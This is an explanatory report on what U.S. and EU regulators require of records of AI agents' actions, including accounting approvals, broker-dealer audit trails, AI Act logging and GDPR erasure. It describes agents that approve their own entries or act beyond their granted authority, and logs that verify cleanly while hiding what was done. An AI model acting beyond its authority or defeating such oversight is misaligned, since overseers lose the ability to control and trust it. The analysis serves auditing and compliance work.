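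## What does Sarbanes-Oxley require when an agent posts accounting entries?

A company whose agent posts accounting entries needs records of what the agent did, because of duties that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 places on the company, its executives and its outside auditor. The need is indirect, since the Act prescribes no audit trail for software. It doesn't list what a trail must contain, as Part 11 does, or set a standard for logging, as HIPAA's Security Rule does. Congress passed the Act after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom to make public companies' financial statements more reliable.

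### Where the need for records comes from

Sections 302 and 404 of the Act cover internal control over financial reporting, the processes that give reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are reliable. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they are responsible for the controls and that the company has disclosed any recent change that materially affected those controls. A company that replaces its reviewers with an agent may have to disclose that change.

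Section 404 requires management to assess the controls every year. At larger public companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on them. SEC rules require management to keep evidence, including documentation, that reasonably supports its assessment. If an agent approves entries and leaves no usable record, management has little evidence that the approvals work.

An older law, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, requires public companies to keep books and records that "accurately and fairly reflect" their transactions in reasonable detail. It also requires controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. A company that records a purchase that never happened breaches the first requirement, even if the entry carries a valid signature.

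Section 802 of Sarbanes-Oxley added section 1519 to Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Under section 1519, anyone who knowingly alters, destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation hasn't started. The section doesn't require anyone to keep a log, and it sets no retention period. A fault that makes an agent delete old logs isn't an offence under section 1519, but an employee who tells the agent to delete them ahead of an SEC inquiry might be committing one.

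The seven-year retention period that people often associate with Sarbanes-Oxley comes from SEC Rule 2-06, which applies to auditors, not the companies they audit. If auditors rely on an extract from an agent's log, they must keep it for seven years after finishing the audit. The rule doesn't set how long the company must keep the log itself.

### How an auditor tests the controls

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of public companies. Those standards bind only the auditor, but they largely determine what evidence a company has to produce. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard on auditing internal control, an auditor who cannot carry out the necessary procedures should decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the engagement. Amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026 do not change the requirements described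 here.

For each important control, the auditor first tests whether its design would prevent or detect a material misstatement (an error large enough to matter to investors) if competent people with the right authority carried it out as prescribed. The auditor then tests whether such people do carry it out that way. Asking staff is the weakest test in the PCAOB's ranking and is never enough on its own. The stronger tests, in increasing order, are watching staff work, inspecting documents, and independently performing the control again.

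Many controls depend on software, so auditors also test general IT controls, which cover access, program changes and computer operations. For an agent, access includes which accounts it can use in the accounting system and who can expand its permissions. Program changes include edits to its prompt. Operations include what happens when a run fails halfway, since an agent that restarts from the beginning could post the same entries twice.

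Segregation of duties divides a task so that nobody can both make an entry and approve it. The auditor needs to know who holds each permission. A log of completed actions doesn't show this, because an agent may have been able to approve its own entries all year without ever doing so.

Auditors also test individual journal entries in a company's general ledger for signs of fraud, especially by managers who override controls. The PCAOB's fraud standard, AS 2401, lists warning signs such as entries by people who don't usually make them, and entries at the end of a period with little explanation. An agent makes the first sign less useful. If a finance director tells the agent to reduce an expense, the ledger shows an entry from the agent's account, which makes thousands of entries a month. The auditor can find the director's involvement only if the company also records who gave the instruction.

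Finally, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces, or to test the controls over them. This includes an agent's signed log, even if its signatures are valid.

### One agent drafts, approves and posts an accrual

An accrual is an entry for a cost that a company has incurred but not yet been invoiced for. Suppose a manufacturer's maintenance contractor usually bills $400,000 a month. In September the contractor works extra shifts worth another $240,000, but its invoice for $640,000 won't arrive until 14 October. The manufacturer has to include the full cost in its September accounts.

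On 30 September an agent drafts an accrual of $400,000, based on earlier invoices. It then checks the draft against the same invoices, approves it and posts it to the ledger. The harness signs a record of each step and anchors the log. Every signature and link is valid, but September's expenses are $240,000 too low.

Independent approval is the control that fails. The approval step used the same data and assumption as the draft, so it could not catch the error. The PCAOB calls this a deficiency in design, because the control would not meet its objective even if it operated as the company intended. If company policy had required the controller (the head of accounting) to approve the entry and the agent had bypassed that requirement, the deficiency would be in operation instead. The signed records help the auditor mainly as evidence that one agent took all three steps.

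The approval would be just as deficient if the contractor's bill had come to exactly $400,000. Under AS 2201, severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to catch a misstatement and on how large it could be, not on whether one has occurred. If the agent posts 300 accruals a month worth $45 million in total, the auditor has to consider all of them. The potential misstatement could exceed $45 million, because an accrual that is too low can be wrong by more than its recorded amount.

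A second control can make up for the deficiency if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) gives an example in a case called *The Vanishing Accrual*. An AI process predicted accruals from past invoices, and when a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the monthly cost. The accounting team noticed during its month-end variance analysis, which compares actual figures with expected ones. The same analysis would probably miss the maintenance error, because a reviewer would expect to see $400,000.

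COSO is a private body of five accounting and auditing associations. Management usually bases its section 404 assessment on COSO's 2013 framework. KPMG (2026) distinguishes that framework, which sets authoritative expectations, from supporting guidance such as the AI paper. An auditor may find the paper useful, but a company can depart from it without breaking a rule.

### Could a second agent approve the entry?

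Giving the approval to a second agent formally separates the steps, but the two agents are likely to make the same mistake if they use the same model and invoice history. An employee who can edit both prompts can also make the agents agree. COSO recommends separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its output, and lists comparison between independent models as one way to check results.

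PCAOB standards don't address whether an agent can be the approver. AS 2201 describes controls performed by "persons" with authority and competence, but it also covers fully automated controls. A company could present the second agent as an automated check, but it would have to show that the check catches errors like the missing $240,000.

COSO's guidance doesn't require a person to approve every entry. In one of its examples, an agent that reconciles accounts posts a match automatically if its confidence is above a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. It sends everything else to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff check a sample of postings afterwards. This approach suits matching better than accruals, because a match compares two existing documents, while an accrual is posted before the invoice arrives.

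### Records that would let an auditor rely on the approval

The simplest fix is to let the agent draft accruals but not approve or post them. The controller then compares the draft with the contractor's timesheets, finds the extra shifts, corrects the amount to $640,000 and approves the entry under her own login. No accrual can be posted to the ledger without that approval.

| What the auditor needs to establish | Record | Source |
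|---|---|---|
| The agent could not approve or post entries | The permissions on its account throughout the period, and every change to them | The ledger's access log |
| The controller approved the entry before it was posted | Her login, the time, and the amounts before and after her correction | The ledger |
| She checked the estimate | The timesheets and her calculation | Her review file |
| The auditor has a full list of drafts to sample from | Every draft from the agent's account | The ledger |
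| An approved version of the agent made the draft | The model version, prompt and settings | The signed action record and the change log |
| The estimate was close to the actual cost | The invoice of 14 October | The contractor |

Most of this evidence comes from outside the agent's log. Suppose the log contains 300 signed drafts for September and the ledger has 312 entries. An auditor who sampled only from the log could never select the 12 missing entries, so the list to sample from has to come from the ledger. The auditor has to test that list too, but the harness doesn't write it.

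The way the controller reviews an entry affects how much the company has to prove about the agent. COSO says management relies on an AI system when management uses the system's output as part of the evidence that a control works. If the controller reads the agent's summary and clicks "approve", she is relying on the agent, so the company needs to keep the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose samples for testing, and show how it resolved exceptions. If she recalculates the accrual from the timesheets herself, COSO accepts less evidence about the agent because the control no longer depends on the agent's output.

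The contractor's invoice is stronger evidence than anything the agent wrote, because the PCAOB generally treats knowledgeable sources outside the company as more reliable than sources inside it. But the auditor usually gets the invoice from the company, which might have altered it. A new paragraph of AS 1105, .10A, requires the auditor to understand where electronic information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must then test whether the company modified it or test the controls that protect it. The change applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), so calendar-year companies will first encounter it in their 2026 audits.

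Signed records can help with this test. If the harness records a hash of the invoice file when it arrives, the auditor can later check that the archived file hasn't changed. The auditor could also compare the agent's figure with that file and find, for example, that the agent misread $640,000 as $604,000. The hash doesn't prove that the contractor sent the file, so for a large amount the auditor may still ask the contractor directly.

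### When the model or the prompt changes

Auditors can often test a conventional automated control less than a manual one. A program that calculates interest works the same way every time until someone changes the program or its data. AS 2201 therefore allows benchmarking. If an auditor tested the program last year, verifies that nobody has changed it, and finds the general IT controls effective, the auditor does not have to repeat the test.

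An agent is a poor candidate for benchmarking. Its answers vary and its vendor may update the model unannounced, which also complicates validation under Part 11. In addition, an employee can change its behaviour in seconds by editing the prompt. The PCAOB suggests supporting benchmarking with evidence such as a report of when the programs in use were compiled, which a customer of a hosted model normally doesn't have.

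Suppose an employee adds one sentence to the accrual agent's prompt on 12 September: "If no estimate is available, use the average of the last three invoices." That sentence could change dozens of accruals at the end of the month, and it would produce the same kind of error as in the maintenance example. COSO recommends treating prompts, models and their settings like other controlled software, with version histories, documented approvals, independent validation and a way to restore the previous version.

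The company should be able to show who asked for this prompt edit, who approved it, when it took effect, and how the new prompt performed on accruals from earlier months whose invoices have since arrived. A hash of the prompt in every signed action record would show which drafts used the new version, but not whether anyone tested or approved the edit.

The timing of a change also matters. The auditor gives an opinion on internal control as of the last day of the fiscal year, but has to see each important control operate for long enough before then to judge it. If a company tests its agent in October and switches models in December, the October tests covered an agent it no longer uses, and the new one may have completed only one month-end close. The auditor can do more tests, but a company would do better to avoid optional changes in the last quarter.

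If a vendor runs the agent and its service is part of the company's accounting system, the vendor's controls are part of the audit too. The auditor can use a report from the vendor's own auditor, but only if it includes tests of whether the controls worked, not just a description of their design. If the period covered by the report ends in September and the company's year ends in December, the auditor must also ask what changed in between, which for an agent should include changes of model.

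The PCAOB has not yet issued guidance on how a company's use of agents affects its audit. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* stated in November 2026 that staff plan guidance on companies' use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting, but didn't define the term. Staff also plan to revise the fraud standard and will consider new technology when they do. Until the guidance is issued, auditors have to apply the existing standards to agents.

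### The audit trail that broker-dealers must keep

Firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, known as broker-dealers, have a much more specific rule. SEC Rule 17a-4(f) comes from the Exchange Act, not from Sarbanes-Oxley, and it sets conditions for keeping required records in electronic form. Until 2023 it allowed only write-once storage. SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a staff guide, explains that firms may now use a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail instead. For as long as the firm must keep the record, the trail has to include:

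- every change to the record and every deletion of any part of it
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record
- the identity of the individual who took the action, "if applicable"
- any other information needed to keep the record authentic and reliable, and to re-create the original

If an agent changes an order record from 1,000 shares to 10,000, the firm must be able to produce the version with 1,000. As with the yield in the batch record, hashes alone wouldn't be enough.

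The guide doesn't explain what "if applicable" means for an agent. A firm could argue that no individual made the change, so there is no name to record. But as with batch records and patient charts, it is safer to record both the agent's own user account and the employee responsible for the run.

The rule also affects firms whose vendors store agent records. A third party that maintains a broker-dealer's required records must file a written promise to let regulators examine them. Cloud providers may file a version adapted to their services, but only if the broker-dealer can reach its records without the provider's help. According to the SEC guide, the adapted version isn't available if the firm must ask the provider to decrypt or transfer the records. If the SEC requests a record, the firm must supply it and any audit trail in a format that common software can read.

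### When agent activity becomes a record

Rule 17a-4(f) governs how a firm stores a record that another provision requires it to keep. Neither the SEC nor the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees most broker-dealers, has set retention rules specifically for AI, according to a panel described in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The panelists said existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system does the work.

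On that view, the content and use of an agent's output determine whether it is a record. Broker-dealers must keep a memorandum of each customer order, so an order that an agent enters needs one too. In *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), Craparo says that output that serves as evidence of a compliance process may be a record, while a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be. She adds that, under FINRA's guidance, a chatbot's exchanges with the public count as communications, which firms often have to keep. Messages between agents inside a firm are harder to classify, and none of these sources gives a clear test for them.

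Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA's annual oversight report addressed agents for the first time in December 2025. FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and that complicated, multi-step tasks can make outcomes hard to trace. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the report advises firms to consider whether they need extra controls such as access restrictions and "action tracking". This advice does not require firms to treat every tool call as a record.

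Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further and concludes that a firm's recordkeeping obligations change materially once an AI system can act as well as generate text. This is the law firm's interpretation, and a more cautious one is that the obligations stay the same but apply more often, because an agent that places orders and writes to customers produces more of the records that firms already have to keep.

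Many firms have put off the decision. Diana says some keep the output of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in their ordinary Microsoft 365 storage for longer than usual, outside their compliance archive, in case regulators later ask for it. This preserves the data, but if the output turns out to be a required record, the firm will have to show that the storage met Rule 17a-4(f) from the start.

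## Can one record format satisfy every regulator?

A company may answer to several regulators. For example, a drug manufacturer listed on a U.S. stock exchange has to keep batch records for the FDA and accounting records for its auditor. It would be simpler to log each agent action once and show everyone the same record.

The most developed attempt at a single format is Gomes Marques's compliance profile, which takes Farley's existing format and makes some of its optional parts compulsory. Gomes Marques works at Asqav, a company whose software produces these records, and wrote *One Receipt, Nine Regulators* to promote the format. The post describes a single record that supports nine regulatory regimes. One of the nine is a voluntary framework from NIST, the U.S. standards agency, and another is a law whose final rule the government had not published by August 2026. The list does not include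 Part 11 or Sarbanes-Oxley.

The profile is an Internet-Draft by one person, and no IETF working group backs it. It can't become an RFC until Farley's draft does. The July 2026 version claims that the profile's records satisfy several legal requirements. After an independent review with 55 findings, Gomes Marques replaced "satisfies" with "provides evidence" in most of the legal mappings in the August version. The July claims are still worth testing because a company buying such a product hopes to hear them.

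### What the profile adds to Farley's format

Farley requires only three fields in every record: its type, the time and the issuer. The profile adds:

- a link to the previous record
- at least one timestamp, either from a timestamp authority or through OpenTimestamps, a service that records hashes on the Bitcoin blockchain
- a hash of the data involved, such as the tool's input, which the company must keep separately
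- a hash of the policy in force, which the company must also keep
- minimum retention periods for seven of the nine regimes

The policy hash is a useful addition. If a company relaxes a rule on Tuesday, later records contain a different hash, and an auditor can look up both versions of the rule. The profile also requires software to record "observation" instead of "allow" when it has not checked any policy.

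Gomes Marques requires a timestamp but lets the issuer run the timestamp authority itself, so the requirement is weaker than it looks. A company that wants an outside anchor has to choose an independent authority or use OpenTimestamps.

The earlier yield correction, from 98.2% to 99.1%, shows why the profile would not work for Part 11. An FDA inspector reading the record would see the company, the time (15:42), the name of the tool, the word "allow" and several hashes. The record would contain neither yield figure, because the format bars tool arguments from the signed record. It might not give a reason for the change, since the profile requires a reason only when the software refuses or limits an action. The required fields don't name the agent in readable form, because its identifier is hashed together with the type of action, the permissions it needed and the time.

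Sarbanes-Oxley would raise a different problem. The profile's record type for accepting a known risk has fields for the person who requested the acceptance and the person who approved it. Gomes Marques says that nothing checks whether they are different people, so an agent that drafts and approves its own accrual could fill in both fields.

The format is still changing, although the promotional post calls it stable. The post's sample record uses `permit`, `signed_at` and `previous_receipt_hash`, where the July draft requires `allow`, `issued_at` and `previousReceiptHash`. The profile also conflicts with the format it builds on. Farley requires the first record in a chain to omit the link to a previous record, while Gomes Marques treats any record without that link as malformed. The two also hash different parts of the previous record, so a verifier must identify the format before it can check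 the chain.

### How the profile maps its fields to the law

| Regime | Duty the profile addresses | What the profile offers | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Logs of high-risk AI systems | Records of actions, with policy hash and risk class | Six months |
| DORA, the EU regulation on financial firms' digital resilience | Recording technology incidents | The part of the chain that covers the incident | Five years, if no other law sets a period |
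| HIPAA Security Rule | Audit controls | Record type, tool name, action hash and chain | Six years |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers' electronic records | Chain and timestamps | Three or six years, depending on the record |
| New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms | Audit trails and incident notices | Chain, timestamps and incident class | Five years |
| CIRCIA, a U.S. law on reporting cyber incidents | Incident reports | Incident class and part of the chain | Two years from the latest required report |
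| Colorado AI Act | Risk policies and impact assessments | Policy hash and risk class | None stated |
| Texas AI governance law | Evidence for a legal safe harbour | A bundle of records for the regulator | Six years for refusals of prohibited uses |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary risk management | Policy hash and chain | None stated |

If an action falls under several regimes, the July draft requires the company to meet the requirements of all of them. If two mandatory requirements conflict, the software must refuse to issue the record and must log the refusal. This prevents a record that breaks one of the rules, but it leaves the auditor without the ordinary record of the action.

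### Does checking signatures count as examining activity?

HIPAA requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems with patient data. In the July version, Gomes Marques claims that the record's fields and chain meet the recording requirement and the verifier's checks meet the examination requirement.

The verifier checks that:

- the signature is valid and the key comes from a trusted source
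- all required fields are present
- the link to the previous record is correct
- at least one timestamp is valid
- the record's time is no more than five minutes ahead of the verifier's clock
- the policy hash matches a policy the company has kept

These checks don't show whether anyone had a good reason to open a chart. In the hospital example, the agent opened 40 charts for Dr. Lee, including those of two patients who had never seen her, and all 40 records could pass. The policy check wouldn't help if the policy let the agent open any chart in the hospital, because the verifier only confirms that the company has kept the policy.

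In the Memorial case, someone misused a valid login, and a log of that activity could also have passed these checks every night for a year.

The claim about recording is more reasonable, but the records cover only actions that pass through the software that issues them, while HIPAA's duty covers every system with patient data. In the August version, Gomes Marques leaves that wider duty to the hospital and describes the verifier's checks as "evidence toward the examination requirement". This is better, but the checks are evidence of the log's condition. Someone still has to examine the activity by comparing the charts with the clinician's patients, or write software that does.

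### Can a hash recreate a deleted order?

A broker-dealer that uses the audit-trail option in Rule 17a-4(f) must be able to re-create the original of any changed or deleted record. In July, Gomes Marques claimed that the chain, the timestamps and the retention rule together satisfy this option when the signed record is the firm's official version of a required record.

Suppose an agent changes the earlier order from 1,000 shares to 10,000, and the order system overwrites the first figure. The signed record contains a hash of the data. If the firm has a backup of the original order and an earlier record of its hash, it can prove that the backup is genuine. If no copy survives, the firm can't rebuild the order from the hash. The signed record also couldn't serve as the official version, because it leaves out tool arguments such as the number of shares.

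The profile requires the firm to keep the underlying data for as long as it keeps the signed record. That helps, but as with the yield correction, the data for this change may contain only the new figure. The firm needs an order system that saves each version, and with such a system it could meet the requirement even without signed records.

The August version claims only that the chain, timestamps and retention rule provide evidence "toward the technical recreation capability". That still somewhat overstates the role of the chain and timestamps, which can authenticate a surviving copy but can't produce one. Gomes Marques also says the profile doesn't cover the firm's other duties under the rule, such as arranging regulators' access to the records.

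The New York mapping has the same weakness. The regulation requires financial firms to maintain systems that can reconstruct material transactions, but the profile offers a chain and timestamps as evidence that nobody has altered the log.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, unlike one that books flights.

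Article 12 requires a system's design to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout the system's lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it reaches the market, and monitor its operation.

Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. Other laws may require longer. Gomes Marques counts calendar months, and six of those last between 181 and 184 days. On that reading, software that deletes logs after 180 days would always delete them too early.

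No company has to meet these duties yet. As *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains, the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

In July, Gomes Marques said that signed records are one way to satisfy the logging capability in Article 12, and that other mechanisms remain valid. Other mechanisms are valid because Article 12 names no format, hash or signature. Whether signed records satisfy it depends on what the company logs. Suppose a recruitment agent opens 200 applications and ranks older applicants lower. The profile's records could show that the policy allowed the agent to open every application, but they need not contain the rankings or the applicants' ages, and someone monitoring the system for discrimination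 would need both.

Gomes Marques partly allows for this by requiring the full set of logs to cover all the purposes in Article 12, but the company still has to work out which events to log. The July claim that a hash chain provides the traceability needed to monitor a system on the market is also too strong, because a chain can't supply information that nobody logged.

Under the profile, if the company's own risk documents require human oversight of an action, a person must review the record, or the software must log that no review took place and give a reason. Logging the omission makes it visible, but doesn't meet the duty in Article 26(2) to assign human oversight. Gomes Marques acknowledges that the reviewer's competence, training and authority are separate responsibilities.

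The August version also corrects a legal claim. The July text included a presumption that a company was not complying with Article 26(1) if it could not produce the policy behind a record's hash. The August text says that the document creates no such presumption in law, and an Internet-Draft has no power to create one.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as "a person approves every external email", or who should write them. A company could therefore meet its logging duty and still be unable to prove the claim.

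### Standards still in progress

Formal standards may eventually guide companies better than a vendor's draft. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, reached stage 50.20 (ISO's code for the start of the final ballot) on 28 August 2026. The European draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, had the status "Under Approval" on 29 September.

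The European standard could carry more legal weight than the Gomes Marques profile, which creates no legal presumption of compliance. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal.

The IETF also has a draft on AI agent identity, called AIMS (AI Identity Management System). Unlike the Gomes Marques and Farley drafts, it is one that an IETF working group has agreed to develop. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), an early version from February, requires each agent to have a unique identifier and explains that audit records rely on that identifier staying the same. The September version is still a work in progress, and its requirements apply only to software that follows it.

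Section 11 of AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to contain at least seven fields. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that these fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine the action's effect. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that an agent sent an email, without recording the recipient. For the yield correction, the log could show that the agent changed a batch record but not which figure it entered. AIMS also leaves each company to set the policy that a reviewer would use to judge the action.

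Vendors are already writing record formats to meet proposed audit requirements. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, by Munoz of Keel API (2026), proposes a signed record that can meet the audit minimum in the draft that preceded AIMS. The software commits to the exact bytes of a request before sending it, and then to a hash of the request it sent. This could reveal a change of recipient between approval and sending, but a reviewer with only the hashes would still need the original request to identify the recipient.

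### Five demands compared

The table below assumes that the company's software signs, chains and anchors each action record, names the agent and the person responsible, and stores hashes instead of the data. "No demand" means that the rules listed don't expressly require the item, although a company may still need it for another reason.

If the software also stored readable values, the entries for old and new values would improve to "in part", but not to "alone", because the harness often doesn't receive the old value. The retention entries would stay the same, since signing a record doesn't keep it in storage.

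| Regime | Identity | Old and new values | Integrity | Retention | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 11 and the drug manufacturing rules | In part: names the agent and employee but doesn't verify them | Not at all | Alone for detecting altered log entries; access controls must protect the logging itself | Not at all: the company must keep the trail as long as the batch record | Not at all: the quality unit must do it |
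| HIPAA Security Rule | In part: names the clinician, but the login has to verify who it is | No demand | No demand for tamper-evident logs as such | No set period for logs | Not at all: the hospital must review activity regularly |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and the audit standards | In part: shows who approved an entry, not who had permission to | Not at all: the ledger must hold the amounts | In part: reveals edits but not missing entries | No set period for the company's log | Not at all: management and the auditor must test the controls |
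| SEC Rule 17a-4(f) | In part: can name the individual, where the rule asks for one | Not at all: a hash can't re-create the original | In part: can authenticate a surviving copy | Not at all: the firm must keep the trail as long as the record | No demand in this rule |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | No general demand | No demand | No demand for tamper evidence | Not at all: the company must keep logs for at least six months | Not at all: the deployer must monitor the system |

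## What should a record leave out, and what does keeping it cost?

Readable values make a signed record more useful to an auditor, but they put sensitive data into a file that the company may keep for years and show to outsiders. If the hospital's harness copied all 40 charts into its records of Dr. Lee's request, the log would hold a second copy of them outside the record system's access controls. If a coding agent ran a command that contained a database password, everyone who received the log would have the password. The company can't remove such content later without breaking the chain.

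A company can deal with a leaked password fairly easily by changing it, but it can't change a patient's diagnosis or take back a trade secret.

### Duties to keep data and duties to erase it

Under HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information it uses or discloses to what the purpose requires. The standard's exemption for disclosures to clinicians for treatment doesn't cover giving a log to an outside auditor. If the auditor only needs to know who opened which chart, the log shouldn't contain test results.

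The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar rule, called data minimisation. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. One exception covers data that EU or member state law requires a company to keep. The exception doesn't mention U.S. law, so a company that keeps Europeans' data only because of a U.S. retention rule needs another justification.

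The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, covers append-only records in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Companies must erase personal data once it has served its purpose and any regulatory retention period has expired. The duty to keep data and the duty to erase it therefore mostly apply one after the other, but deleting anything from a signed chain is difficult. The EDPB doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse. In its report on the public consultation, EDPB (2026) lists the view that a blockchain's immutability overrides the GDPR among the misinterpretations it received.

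The EDPB's guidelines are about blockchains, and part of them doesn't apply to a chain that one company runs for itself. But the GDPR applies to personal data in any log, and the guidelines' safeguards also suit an agent's hash chain.

### What leaving out the raw request can lose

*CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a tool that records access decisions for two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The tool leaves the raw request out of its evidence because the request may contain secrets. Instead, it converts each request to a common form and hashes the result.

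The conversion can lose information. Zhou gave the Codex converter two test commands, one with the single argument `a b` and one with the separate arguments `a` and `b`. The converter joined the arguments with spaces, so both commands became the same text and got the same hash. When Zhou ran them, the first printed "a b" and the second "ab". The inputs were artificial, and Zhou doesn't show that the current version of Codex would produce such a pair. Still, a company that wants to prove exactly which command ran should hash the complete request before any conversion and keep the original in a separate, protected store.

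### Why a plain hash can give the data away

Replacing a value with its hash protects it only if the value is hard to guess. If the hospital gives each patient a seven-digit number and logs its SHA-256 hash, there are only ten million possible numbers to try. A computer that hashes a million a second will find any patient's number within ten seconds, and it can save the results to look up every other patient instantly. The yields in the batch record were also easy to guess.

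The EDPB considers plain hashes generally insufficient to protect personal data on a public blockchain. Hashing patient numbers doesn't de-identify a log under HIPAA either. Under the rule in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a code in de-identified data must not be derived from information about the patient, and a hash of the patient number is derived from such information.

A commitment repairs the weakness by mixing in a random secret, called a salt. For a value m and a salt s, the software computes

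c = H(s ‖ m)

and puts only c in the record. Someone who suspects that the record concerns patient 4829113 now has to guess the salt as well. With a 128-bit salt there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years. To prove which patient it was, the hospital reveals s and m, and the auditor repeats the calculation. The hospital can't name a different patient instead, because it would need a second pair with the same hash.

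The salt has to stay out of the record, because an attacker who finds it next to the hash again needs only ten million guesses. Each hash also needs its own salt. If the whole log used one salt, every record about a patient would contain the same hash, and a reader could count that patient's visits without knowing the name. If that salt leaked, everyone in the log would be exposed.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes using commitments for sensitive tool arguments to meet the GDPR's minimisation rule. The system is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no measurements.

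### Revealing one field at a time

If each field has its own commitment, a company can reveal some fields and keep others hidden. Mih (2026), in *Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules*, gives an example in which the company hides the field `operator`, whose value is `acme-corp`:

1. The software generates a 128-bit salt.
2. It writes a list of three items, the salt, the name `operator` and the value `acme-corp`, in JCS form.
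3. It hashes the list, adds the hash to the record and removes the original field.
4. It signs the record.

To reveal the field later, the company hands over the list, and the verifier hashes it and checks that the hash appears in the record. Every reader gets the same signed record, but the company can reveal all the fields to a regulator and only the decision to a business partner. Sahu notes that companies can apply this method to the `params` field without changing the rules for the signature or the chain. If the hospital put the patient, the clinician and the request number in separate commitments, it could show a reviewer who made request 7731 without identifying the patients.

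Mih also recommends adding decoys, which are random hashes with no field behind them, so that readers can't count the hidden fields. But the auditor then can't tell a decoy from a field the company is hiding. Mih limits this problem by requiring some fields to stay visible, including the time, the type of action, the decision and the link to the previous record. The verifier also has to report how many policy checks remain hidden. If a company shows that a payment passed its spending limit check but hides a check the payment failed, the auditor still learns that another check exists.

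The fields that must stay visible include a hash of the request. If the hash has no salt and the request is short and predictable, such as opening one chart, an outsider may be able to guess the request even though the company has hidden everything else.

### Erasing data without breaking the chain

Suppose record 2 in the travel agency's log contains a passenger's name, and the passenger asks the agency to erase it. Blanking out the name would break the chain, and if the agency re-signed the log, it would no longer match its earlier anchors.

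If record 2 contains only a commitment, the agency can delete the name and the salt from a separate store without changing the record, so every signature and link still verifies. The EDPB describes a similar outcome for blockchains, in which an entry has lost its meaning but people can still use it to check the integrity of the other entries. This works only if nothing else identifies the passenger. A booking reference in the same record could, as could a backup that still holds the salt.

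Another method is to encrypt the content and later destroy the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues store encrypted content outside the chain, with a different key for each record, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand needs only three keys. Erasure is harder in their design because the software calculates each record's key from a batch key, and anyone with the batch key can recreate a deleted record key. Destroying the batch key makes up to 100 records unreadable, unless the company first re-encrypts the ones it wants to keep. The software calculates the batch keys from a master secret, so anyone who still has that secret could recreate them too. A company that expects erasure requests would do better to give each record an independent random key.

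Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. The EDPB treats encrypted data and salted hashes as personal data, and warns that deleting a key protects people only until someone breaks the algorithm. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the EDPB's guidelines advise against putting personal data on a blockchain in plain, encrypted or hashed form.

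Regulators may be more lenient about what an outside auditor holds. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. An auditor with only the commitments might hold anonymous data, while the hospital, which has the salts, holds personal data. The draft isn't final, and the auditor's data wouldn't be anonymous if the records identified people in some other way.

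Once the data is gone, a commitment proves only that something existed. Suppose the hospital deletes the patient numbers and salts after a year, and the employee complains in the second year that someone opened her chart. Nobody can tell from the signed records whether hers was one of the 40. Even an old printout with her number wouldn't help, because a reviewer can't match the number to a commitment without the salt. A company that deletes data too early can therefore breach a retention rule while its log still passes every check. The company should log each deletion with the reason and the person responsible, so that a reviewer can tell routine erasure from the destruction of evidence.

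### How much storage and time it takes

Signed records need little storage. At 2,000 bytes per record, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day produces 20 MB of records a day. Over six years (2,192 days), that comes to about 44 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The table uses the same number of actions with some measured sizes and with the full text that a model receives. The last row assumes 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) at four bytes each.

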